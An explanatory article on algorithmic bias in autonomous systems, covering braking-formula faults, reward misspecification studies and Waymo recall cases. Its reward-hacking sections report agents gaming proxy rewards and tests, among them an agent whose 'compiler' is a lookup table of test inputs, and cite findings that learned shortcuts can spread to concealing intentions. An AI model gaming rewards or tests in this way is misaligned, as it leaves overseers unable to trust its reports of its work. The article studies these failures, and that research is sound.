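# Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems from misspecified functions, coding errors and latent bugs

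## What counts as bias, and the three kinds of fault

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include self-driving cars, flight-control computers, warehouse robots and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. Algorithmic bias in such a system is a systematic deviation of its output or behaviour from a stated standard. News coverage mostly uses the phrase for unfair treatment of a group of people, usually caused by skewed training data, but the definition also covers a car that brakes too late on every wet road. The cause of the late braking may be something other than training data. The car's designers may have chosen the wrong formula, its programmers may have coded the right one incorrectly, or the code may contain a mistake that has no effect until the car reaches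 a certain speed.

### The loop, and where a function sits in it

Autonomous systems work in a cycle. Sensors take measurements, an estimator uses them to work out the situation (such as a car's speed and its distance from the next obstacle), a decision stage picks an action, and motors, brakes or program calls carry it out. By then the situation has changed, and the cycle starts again, many times a second in a vehicle. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the "brain" of any autonomous system as a collection of algorithms for sensing, learning, planning, deciding or acting. Code runs at every stage, so a coding error can enter at any of them.

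Objectives and decision rules belong mostly to the decision stage. An objective function is the quantity that a planner, controller or learner maximises or minimises. For a path planner, it might be a sum of penalties for travel time, jerkiness and closeness to obstacles; the planner scores a set of candidate paths and takes the one with the lowest total. A decision rule specifies an action more directly, such as braking when the gap ahead falls below a set distance. In a system that learns, developers use the objective earlier, during training, to shape the policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does. The objective is then usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want.

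The control cycle corrects many errors, but not those in the function that turns measurements into actions. If a gust pushes the car left, the next measurement shows the drift and the controller steers right. A speed sensor that reads a little high and then a little low does little harm, because the readings average out. But the cycle applies the same function on every pass, so a fault in that function produces the same error under the same conditions, which distinguishes bias from noise.

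### Bias as deviation from a standard

The broad definition of bias comes from Danks and London (2017), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, they complained that debates on the subject had lumped many distinct issues together under one pejorative word, and they returned to an older, neutral sense in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, narrowed this to "systematic" deviation, which excludes one-off slips.

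Under this definition, calling a system biased requires naming the standard it deviates from. Danks and London describe a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It may show no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to driving across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it. For a braking system, the standard might be that the car stops short of any obstacle throughout its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. If the standard did not specify the weather, some late braking would no longer count as a deviation.

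Danks and London then sort biases by where they come from. Training data bias arises when the data don't match the setting where the system will work, as with the Pittsburgh car. Algorithmic focus bias arises when an algorithm uses information that some standard forbids, or leaves out information that another requires. Algorithmic processing bias arises in the algorithm itself, for example when it relies on a statistically biased estimator, a formula whose estimates are off on average. Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the conditions its developers intended, such as an American self-driving car on British roads. Interpretation bias arises when a user, or another part of the system, misinterprets an algorithm's output.

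Wrong functions and wrong code belong mainly under processing bias, because they can skew the output even when the inputs are perfect. This classification stretches Danks and London's scheme a little. They do not discuss coding errors or claim that their five sources of bias are exhaustive, and they think that many and perhaps most processing biases are deliberate. For example, a statistician accepts a biased estimator because its results vary less on small samples, and a weapons designer adds an "ethical governor" that blocks firing near a protected historical site, even though this hinders the mission. By contrast, nobody intended the car to brake late. UNIDIR comes closer to such unintended cases when it warns in its primer that learning algorithms need built-in assumptions about the environment, and that wrong assumptions will probably bias a weapon system even if its developers and users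 did everything else correctly.

### One formula, three faults

Suppose a car has an emergency rule: brake fully once the gap to the obstacle ahead shrinks to the braking distance. At constant deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v takes v/a seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so its braking distance is

d = v²/2a

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road where the brakes give 8 m/s², the braking distance is 400/16 = 25 m, so the car starts braking 25 m away and stops just in time. A real system would add reaction time and a safety margin.

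In rain, the tyres can brake the car at only 4 m/s², so it needs 400/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. But the designer specified 8 m/s², from which the program correctly computes 25 m. Braking at 4 m/s² over 25 m reduces v² only from 400 to 200, so the car reaches the obstacle still doing about 14 m/s (51 km/h). This is misspecification, in which the specification differs from what its authors wanted, so correct code still behaves wrongly. Feedback can't correct the error, because the brakes are already fully on by the time the shortfall shows in the measurements.

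Setting a to 4 m/s² in the specification would fix the fault on wet roads, but the car would then brake twice as early as it needs to on every dry one. An icy road that allowed only 1 m/s² would require a braking distance of 200 m. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, describe the same problem in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that offers provable safety for behaviour such as minimum following distance. They report that allowing for worst-case variation may sharply reduce what the car is permitted to do, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety at all. The right value of a therefore depends on the vehicle, the road, the weather and how cautious the designers are willing to make the car.

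In a coding error, the specification is right but the program departs from it. Suppose the road is dry again and the specified figure of 8 m/s² is correct. The speed sensor delivers the number 20, meaning metres per second, but the braking routine reads it as 20 km/h, which is 5.56 m/s. It computes a stopping distance of 5.56²/16, or about 1.9 m, so the car begins to brake less than two metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 19 m/s.

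For the latent bug, give the program the right formula and the right units. To avoid fractions, the programmer stores speed in tenths of a metre per second, so that 20 m/s becomes 200, and squares it in a signed 16-bit integer. Such a variable holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The square of 200 is 40,000, which does not fit, and on a machine where values wrap round it becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. Convert that back to ordinary units, divide by 16, and the braking distance comes out at about −16 m. No real gap ever shrinks to minus sixteen metres, so the car never brakes. At 18.1 m/s and below, nothing is wrong: 181² is 32,761, which fits with six to spare, while 182² is 33,124 and does not. The limit works out at 65 km/h, and a test programme on city streets at 50 km/h will pass every time. (At 30 m/s the square wraps far enough to come out positive again, and the program returns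 a plausible-looking 15 m where the car needs 56.)

The wrong deceleration halves the calculated braking distance at every speed, but only on wet roads. The unit mix-up divides it by 3.6², about 13, at every speed and in all weather, so the first test drive should expose it. The overflow has no effect up to 18.1 m/s, but just above that speed the car stops responding to obstacles. A bug is latent only because its effects appear late. The cause is usually an ordinary coding error, but it can also be a gap in the specification that no one encounters for years.

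Danks and London acknowledge that their sources of bias overlap, as these cases show. The unit mix-up matches their description of interpretation bias, in which the information one algorithm produces does not fit what the system using it needs. The wet-road failure would be transfer context bias if the makers had intended the car only for dry climates. Misspecification fits better in Fazelpour and Danks's list of sources, which puts problem specification first, ahead of data and modelling. They also treat the choice of objective function as a further point at which developers build values into an algorithm. Their running example is a university that wants to predict "student success". First-year and second-year grades are both reasonable measures, but a university that picks first-year grades may disadvantage minority students if those students face additional challenges in that year, even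 if every line of the code is correct.

### "Bugs", and who answers for them

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the word "bug" to cover "modeling, design, and coding errors" alike. Writing about accountability, she argued that if people regard bugs as inevitable, as natural hazards of any substantial system, nobody has to answer for the harm they do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, returns to this argument and points out that which bugs count as inevitable can change. Better debugging tools can turn a bug that was once unavoidable into a sign of sloppiness. Machine learning can have the opposite effect, since developers can present a harmful misclassification as ordinary statistical error. The paper imagines a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can call any mistakes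 within the remaining 6% expected, and if accuracy later drops well below the promise, they can blame a "bug" rather than admit that they were negligent or that the model generalises poorly.

Cooper and colleagues also apply the modelling half of Nissenbaum's phrase to learned systems. A developer who assumes that a linear model is enough has ruled out every nonlinear pattern before training starts, and no amount of good data will let the model learn one. This is the same mistake as the fixed 8 m/s², made at a different stage. Using a single word for all these faults is unhelpful in practice as well as morally, because different people have to fix them. The programmer can fix the overflow alone, but someone with authority over the specification has to decide what the car should assume about rain.

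### From fault to failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing use a stricter vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. In the overflow example, the undersized variable is the fault, the −25,536 in memory is the error, and the missing brake command is the failure.

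A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, here any speed whose square is more than the variable can hold. The resulting error need not become a failure. On an empty motorway the car computes −16 m thousands of times without consequence, because it never uses the value. When components depend on one another, the failure of one reaches the next as an external fault, as Avižienis and colleagues describe. The brake hardware in the example works correctly but does nothing because it receives no command.

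Avižienis and colleagues count a service as having failed when it does not comply with the specification or when the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The wet-road car therefore contains a fault even though its program is correct. They would class the fault as deliberate but non-malicious, a bad decision rather than a slip. The designer meant to write 8, perhaps to keep the car from braking too cautiously, and did not realise that the decision was a fault. This complicates the contrast with Danks and London's deliberate biases, because the designer intended the number, though nobody intended its effect in the rain.

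Misspecification, coding errors and latent bugs all produce systematic failures, which follow from a defect in the specification, design or code and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. Random failures come from causes such as hardware wear or a burst of radiation, and nobody can predict when they will happen. Identical backups protect much better against random failures than against systematic ones. If a braking computer has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during some period, and a car uses the majority result from three of them, the chance that two or more break down is about three in a million, provided they break down independently. But if all three have the overflow bug, they all compute −16 m at 20 m/s, as does every other car running the same program. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical channels as protection against physical faults, but for a development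 fault that recurs reliably they call for separately designed and implemented versions. Even those versions would not protect the wet-road car if every team worked from a specification that used the value 8.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a program meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what people want the system to do. The wet-road car passes verification. An engineer could prove that its program returns v²/16 for every speed, and the car would still hit the obstacle in the rain. To catch the fault, somebody has to drive on a wet road or ask where the 8 came from. The unit mix-up fails verification on a single test, because an input of 20 m/s returns 1.9 m when the specification requires 25 m. The overflow should fail too, but testers try only a sample of inputs, and the program passes if that sample ends at 50 km/h.

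Validating a specification is harder than verifying a program against it. A tester verifying a program can use the specification as the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Someone validating the specification has no such document and must judge it against a purpose that may be mostly unwritten and real-world conditions that no one has fully listed. Avižienis and colleagues call failures caused by a faulty specification "subjective and disputable", and say people may recognise one only after it has occurred, from its consequences.

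## How a wrong objective turns into wrong behaviour

The wet-road car followed a rule with one wrong number, and anyone who read the rule could have worked out when the car would brake. It is harder to predict behaviour from an objective function, because designers see the behaviour only after a planner or learning algorithm has searched for whatever scores well. A small mistake in the objective can therefore produce behaviour that none of them foresaw.

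### The proxy gap and the search that finds it

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more. The sum of the rewards over a run is the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Many systems multiply a reward by γ, a number just below 1, for each step of delay, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Training increases the expected return, whatever the designers intended the rewards to achieve.

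Designers can seldom measure the true reward, r\*, so they train on a proxy, r̃. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, call the difference the proxy gap:

Δ = r\* − r̃

A difference between the proxy reward and the true reward does no harm by itself. For example, a proxy that doubles every true reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true order of preference, so that some worse behaviour scores higher than a better one.

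Suppose a warehouse robot's planner picks the path with the highest proxy score, using invented numbers. Path A has a true score of 10 and a proxy score of 10. Path B has a true score of 8 and a proxy score of 9. Path C squeezes past a shelf, which the proxy does not penalise, so it has a true score of 2 and a proxy score of 14. A weak planner that generates only A and B picks A, which is the right choice. With a faster processor, the planner also generates C and picks it. The objective was equally wrong before the upgrade, but the error went unnoticed because the planner never generated C.

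In general, the proxy score equals the true score minus the gap, and an optimiser seeks the highest proxy score. It can raise that score through better behaviour or through behaviour that the proxy overrates, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A path across a warehouse can only be so good, and after that any further gain has to come from overrating. Because the optimiser selects actions partly for the errors in the score, these errors don't average out as sensor noise does, and scattered mistakes in an objective become a consistent bias.

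This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe what happens when the proxy is a learned model. Early in training, proxy reward and real quality rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. When the proxy reward keeps rising while true performance falls, researchers call it reward hacking.

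### Three ways to get a traffic reward wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts wrong rewards into three types and illustrates each with road traffic. Misweighting means that the reward includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. If a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, to keep carbon emissions down, a reward that underweights acceleration lets emissions rise. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. For example, "congestion" can mean long commutes or low average velocity, and the designer may pick the one the city didn't mean. A scope misspecification measures over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors velocity only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

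Pan and colleagues then built nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulators: road traffic that mixes self-driving cars with human-like ones, a COVID-19 epidemic with population data from Austin, Texas, the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained neural-network policies of different sizes, the largest with a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored them on the true reward. The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size and the policy's behaviour visibly changed, which they call a phase transition.

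| Simulator | What the proxy gets wrong | Type | True reward falls? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
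| COVID-19 | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a policy that controls the acceleration of self-driving cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. Its designers cared about mean commute time but rewarded it for the mean velocity of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp and keep them there. The mean velocity rose because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, even though the passengers in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

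A hypothetical example shows how average speed can rise while average travel time gets worse. Suppose 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 1,000 m to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 20 m/s and arrive after 50 s. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 m/s and arrive after 40 s, but the ramp car takes 600 s.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean velocity in the first 40 s | 20 m/s | (19 × 25 + 0)/20 = 23.75 m/s |
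| Mean commute time | 50 s | (19 × 40 + 600)/20 = 68 s |

Mean velocity improves by 19%, but mean commute time worsens by 36%. Stopping the ramp car saves the other drivers 190 s in total, so total commute time rises once the ramp car loses more than that. The velocity reward can't capture this loss. A car's speed can't fall below zero, so stopping the ramp car lowers the average by 1 m/s however long it waits, while its commute time has no upper limit.

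The other harmful proxies caused less dramatic failures. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored well on the reward they were trained on but badly on the true reward, which also counted the political damage of restricting people before they could see many infections. For the diabetic patient, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Whether that counts as harm depends on the standard, since a patient with good insurance might prefer this treatment.

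Four of the nine proxies did no damage. In one of these cases, the Riverraid agent was rewarded for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, while its true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised the score because a plane in Riverraid earns points by passing checkpoints. More generally, Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking where proxy and true reward were highly correlated. A moderate correlation did not prevent harm, since in most of the harmful cases it was still clearly positive. Misweighting lowered true reward in one case out of four, compared with three out of four for ontological errors, where the proxy measures the wrong quantity. This difference is plausible, because a misweighted reward still gives some weight to everything the designers care about, but nine proxies are too few to establish a rule.

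The "harmless" label applies only to the capability that the researchers varied. The table lists the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless across network sizes. In a separate test of what appears to be the same proxy, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Some agents with the shooting penalty also found a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran, which earned them a high reward for surviving peacefully. Agents can exploit a coding error in a correctly designed reward in the same way.

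### Rewarding the means

Designers often reward an agent for progress as well as for success, because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that in some environments even a small reward for progress leads to the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. The instrumental goal, an intermediate state, gives −1 because reaching it takes effort. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. In the first two states, the agent can stay or move on. Moving on from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε per step, so the agent spends most of its time waiting there.

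With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs about 100 steps to leave the common state and one step at each of the other two, so a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. No policy does better. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20 = 5 at the halfway station and is correct everywhere else. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays at the halfway station earns 5 per step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step forever, the lowest average the environment allows.

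Parking already wins once the halfway station pays more than about 0.99, less than a hundredth of the reward at the goal. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a proxy that mixes reward with value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where V is the value of a state and β the degree of confusion (the units and the zero point are free). The halfway station has a terrible reward but an excellent value, since it lies one step away from 100. That is why a little confusion goes a long way: with these numbers, a β of about 2% is enough. Their theorem states that for any fixed β above zero, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy earn −1 per step.

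The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in any environment where the agent can't visit the highly rewarding states often and can easily revisit states that are valuable but give well below average reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had learned its reward from human feedback climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016, the boat received reward for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets without finishing the lap. A simulated bicycle from 1998 received reward for getting closer to its destination, so it rode in circles.

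The bicycle's designers wrote their reward by hand, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the confusion came from the data, as Marklund and colleagues explain. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour and the software fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clip. But a person who sees the agent climbing towards the key prefers that clip because of what will come next. Under their model of such choices, with unlimited data and clips one step long, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely confused. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a blend of the true reward and the value function. A method for rewarding progress without changing which policy is best has existed since 1999, but it requires the designer to know which part of the reward is for progress.

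### Language models and flawed graders

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training language models, and Wang and colleagues trace a gap in each common source of reward. With human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It reduces everything they value to one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can earn reward without better content. When another AI system judges the answers, its blind spots become part of the objective. Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or a stored answer for a maths problem, test only the result, although they look the most objective. A model that guesses the answer and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that works it out.

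Researchers can seldom retrain a commercial model to see where a behaviour came from, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used toy problems. They turned a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text and trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. Each world has a visible reward, on which the model trains, and a hidden score that measures what the designers intended. In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers intended it to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step on and off one arrow tile repeatedly. Their visible reward settled at about +22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly +50 for completing laps. Before training, the same models had scored near the minimum on both measures, so the training produced the gap.

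The oscillating models earned less visible reward than they could have. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, drove real laps without any training on the task and averaged 24 on the visible score and 48 on the hidden one. The training algorithm generates several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Stepping back and forth scored reliably from the start, and no attempt in the sample completed a lap, so the algorithm had nothing better to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao therefore attribute the hacking to a failure of exploration as well as to the reward. They tried step-by-step credit for good moves, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied output, but none of these removed the hacking where they tested it. A stronger bonus for variety reduced the output to nonsense. The test environments are tiny, and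 the researchers stopped two of the 14-billion-parameter runs, including the one on Boat Race, before they had fully converged.

Training also created failures in a setting closer to commercial use. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. With the smallest model (2 billion parameters), the reward rose throughout training while a separate language model, used as a judge, rated the answers lower and lower. The judge classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking. Hacks were even more common among answers that earned more reward than the model's answers had before reinforcement learning, so the reward gains came disproportionately from hacks. The judge came from the same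 family as the trained models, so its errors may overlap with theirs.

Wang and colleagues also worry that a model that learns one shortcut may learn more generally to work out what the evaluator will accept. They cite experiments in which training on seemingly harmless shortcuts led to wider misbehaviour, such as concealing intentions, that could persist through later safety training. Their explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, is that any evaluator reduces many human aims to a simple score and so gives very different behaviours the same score. This fits the cases they collect but remains a hypothesis.

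### Does more capability make it worse?

Pan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that more capable agents often get higher proxy reward and lower true reward from the same flawed objective. If that held generally, every improvement in AI would make existing misspecifications more harmful. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it suggests the opposite.

With Yao and colleagues' crude reward, the share of answers that counted as hacking fell as models grew, from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. But 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

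*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. A hidden set of tests combined the same features the way a real user would. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. The gap grew with the size of the job, and among the worst tenth of runs it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of the test inputs.

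That lookup table is clearly a hack, but the average gap is harder to interpret. A weak model that attempts a real database but can't make its parts work together produces the same numbers as one that writes code just to pass the tests. Zhao and colleagues also did no training, and they measured capability with a single general-knowledge exam. Their result therefore shows that stronger models build better software under a fixed set of tests, but not necessarily that they hack less.

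The grid worlds give little support to either side. Results in Boat Race looked the same at 7 and 14 billion parameters. In another world, a shortcut crosses a tile that always lowers the hidden score but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. There the hidden score rose from about 10 in the better runs at 7 billion to about 25 at 14 billion, but the visible reward rose just as much, from 25 to 40. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend to Yao and colleagues. In its environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once models also showed measurable signs of modelling the evaluator.

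These results are consistent with each other if capability makes a system better both at finding high-scoring behaviour and at inferring what its designers meant. Pan's policies could improve only in the first way. The network driving the car on the ramp learned about driving only from the proxy, so extra capacity could only help it score higher. A language model starts with a lot of information about what people usually want from an answer or a database, and a larger model has more. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, capability should help where the intention is easy to infer and harm where the reward is the only guide. The controllers in vehicles and robots are mostly closer to the second case. The 2022 claim would then remain a warning about some systems but would not hold for all of them.

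### Training against a reward you don't trust

The most direct remedy is a better reward. When Yao and colleagues added a check of each answer against keywords from a reference answer, their 32-billion-parameter model's hacking rate fell from 18.3% to 11.9%, and the share of answers that had got worse fell from 54.9% to 26.4%. But a further reward for citing visual evidence, verified by keyword search, raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%, because a model could mention objects without having looked at them. Auditors can catch some of these flaws in both driving rewards and benchmark graders before training starts.

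The training algorithm also affects how often models hack a reward, at least under extreme pressure. Yao and colleagues tried a reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO, the group-comparison method that Çağatan and Zhao also used, and 67–68% with a close relative called RLOO. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% on the smallest model to 45.5% at 8 billion parameters. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps outputs closer to those the evaluator was trained on. Çağatan and Zhao's training included a small penalty of this kind, but their models still learned to oscillate.

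Another approach is to leave training unchanged and check the resulting policy for bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues took a small policy that people had checked, compared its actions with those of an unknown policy in the same situations, and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a highway-bottleneck task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, and a user would not know in advance which task that would be.

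Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, builds the distrust into the agent's choices. The agent keeps several independent estimates of each action's value and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. It then picks the action with the highest

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

where μ is the average estimate, σ₁ is the disagreement among the agent's own estimates, σ₂ is the disagreement among the annotators, and λ, α and β set how much disagreement counts. Take λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, settings that Singha used, with invented estimates. A tempting action with μ = 8, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 3 scores 8/11, or 0.73. A duller one with μ = 5 and both disagreements at 0.1 scores 5/1.5, or 3.33, and wins.

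On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that the proxy rewards highly but the true objective penalises, this agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, against about 4,290 for a standard deep-learning agent, a reduction of 93.6%. On a smaller grid the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, so the agent avoided most of the harm but achieved little good. Singha puts the remaining gap between observed and true return at 3.2, which doesn't match the reported returns of 9.1 and −4.0. The formula also works badly for actions with a negative estimate. Dividing −8 by 11 gives −0.73, so uncertainty makes a bad action look nearly harmless. Singha's proof that the filter behaves well covers only non-negative estimates.

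The test favoured the method as well. Singha simulated the three annotators and programmed them to disagree at the traps, so the disagreement occurred exactly where the flaw was. Many real misspecifications produce no disagreement. Annotators who rated the highway by its mean velocity would all have rated the stopped ramp car highly, and the agent's estimates would have converged on the same answer. With σ₁ and σ₂ both near zero, the formula would barely change the wrong reward.

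## Wrong thresholds, priorities and assumptions in decision rules

People write many of an autonomous system's rules by hand, such as when to brake, which vehicle to give way to and when to hand over to the pilot. Such a rule can cause a crash even when the code runs exactly as written, although it doesn't search for its own flaws as an optimiser does. A threshold may be in the wrong place, as with the wet-road car, or two goals may be in the wrong order. The software may discard a fact that still matters, or the designers may have assumed something false about the world or the operator.

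### A threshold in the wrong place

On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody. Waymo recalled 3,791 of its own vehicles. In its filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

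The sensors and the detection software had therefore worked. The rule received a warning of possible deep water and produced a response between ignoring it and stopping. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so any account of the rule is inference. The simplest explanation is that on faster roads the rule required more certainty before stopping the car than the danger justified.

A designer has a reason to set that threshold high, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C_w the cost of driving into deep water and C_s the cost of stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice when pC_w is greater than (1 − p)C_s, which means when

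p > C_s / (C_s + C_w)

Suppose driving into deep water causes 50 units of harm, and a needless stop causes 1 unit on a quiet street but 10 on a fast road. The car should then stop when the probability of deep water is above 2% on the street or above 17% on the fast road. If the designer has set the fast-road threshold at 50%, a car that estimates a 30% probability drives on, with an expected harm of 15 units, compared with 7 for stopping.

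Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many uncertain obstacles, because halving a car's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter and gives the sensors more time. But water deep enough to float a car will float it at any speed. A correct rule would have needed an estimate of the depth or of the chance that the road was impassable, a threshold based on the consequences of both stopping and driving on, and a requirement to stop short of the water if doubt remained.

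### Two goals in the wrong order

Some decision rules rank goals instead of weighing them. The software discards every action that violates the top goal, then applies the next goal to the actions that remain. Designers like this arrangement for safety rules because convenience cannot outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked goal. It also means that whenever two goals conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails.

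A robot can act dangerously because its rules are ranked in the wrong order, even if each rule is reasonable and it senses everything correctly. For example, a delivery robot on a traffic island might have a wheelchair user waiting behind it and a car approaching. If it can only stay or cross, staying breaks its rule against blocking people, and crossing breaks its rule against entering the road in front of a moving car. If the rule about blocking comes first, the robot rolls out in front of the car. Testing each rule separately would not reveal the error, and on most trips the order has no effect because some action satisfies both rules. The rule about moving cars should come first, and preferably the robot should also have another option, such as moving aside on the island.

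Waymo's recall filings contain two apparent cases of wrong priorities. Its cars drove on past stopped school buses because the software gave higher priority to not impeding other vehicles than to remaining stopped, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars drove through freeway construction zones because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zones, or both.

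### An instruction that lapsed too soon

If a rule uses only what the sensors currently detect, anything hidden from view stops affecting the decision. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Two motoring and technology outlets report this sequence from Waymo's recall filing, in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Both infer that the software kept no memory of the signal, an interpretation that fits the sequence well.

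A crash report from Austin, Texas, that Waymo submitted the same month probably describes the same collision. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the other car entered the intersection because an officer had directed it to. The Waymo car, travelling at 8 mph, slowed to yield, but the two cars touched. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles were towed. If this is the same crash, the officers were directing traffic successfully until the robotaxi stopped following their directions.

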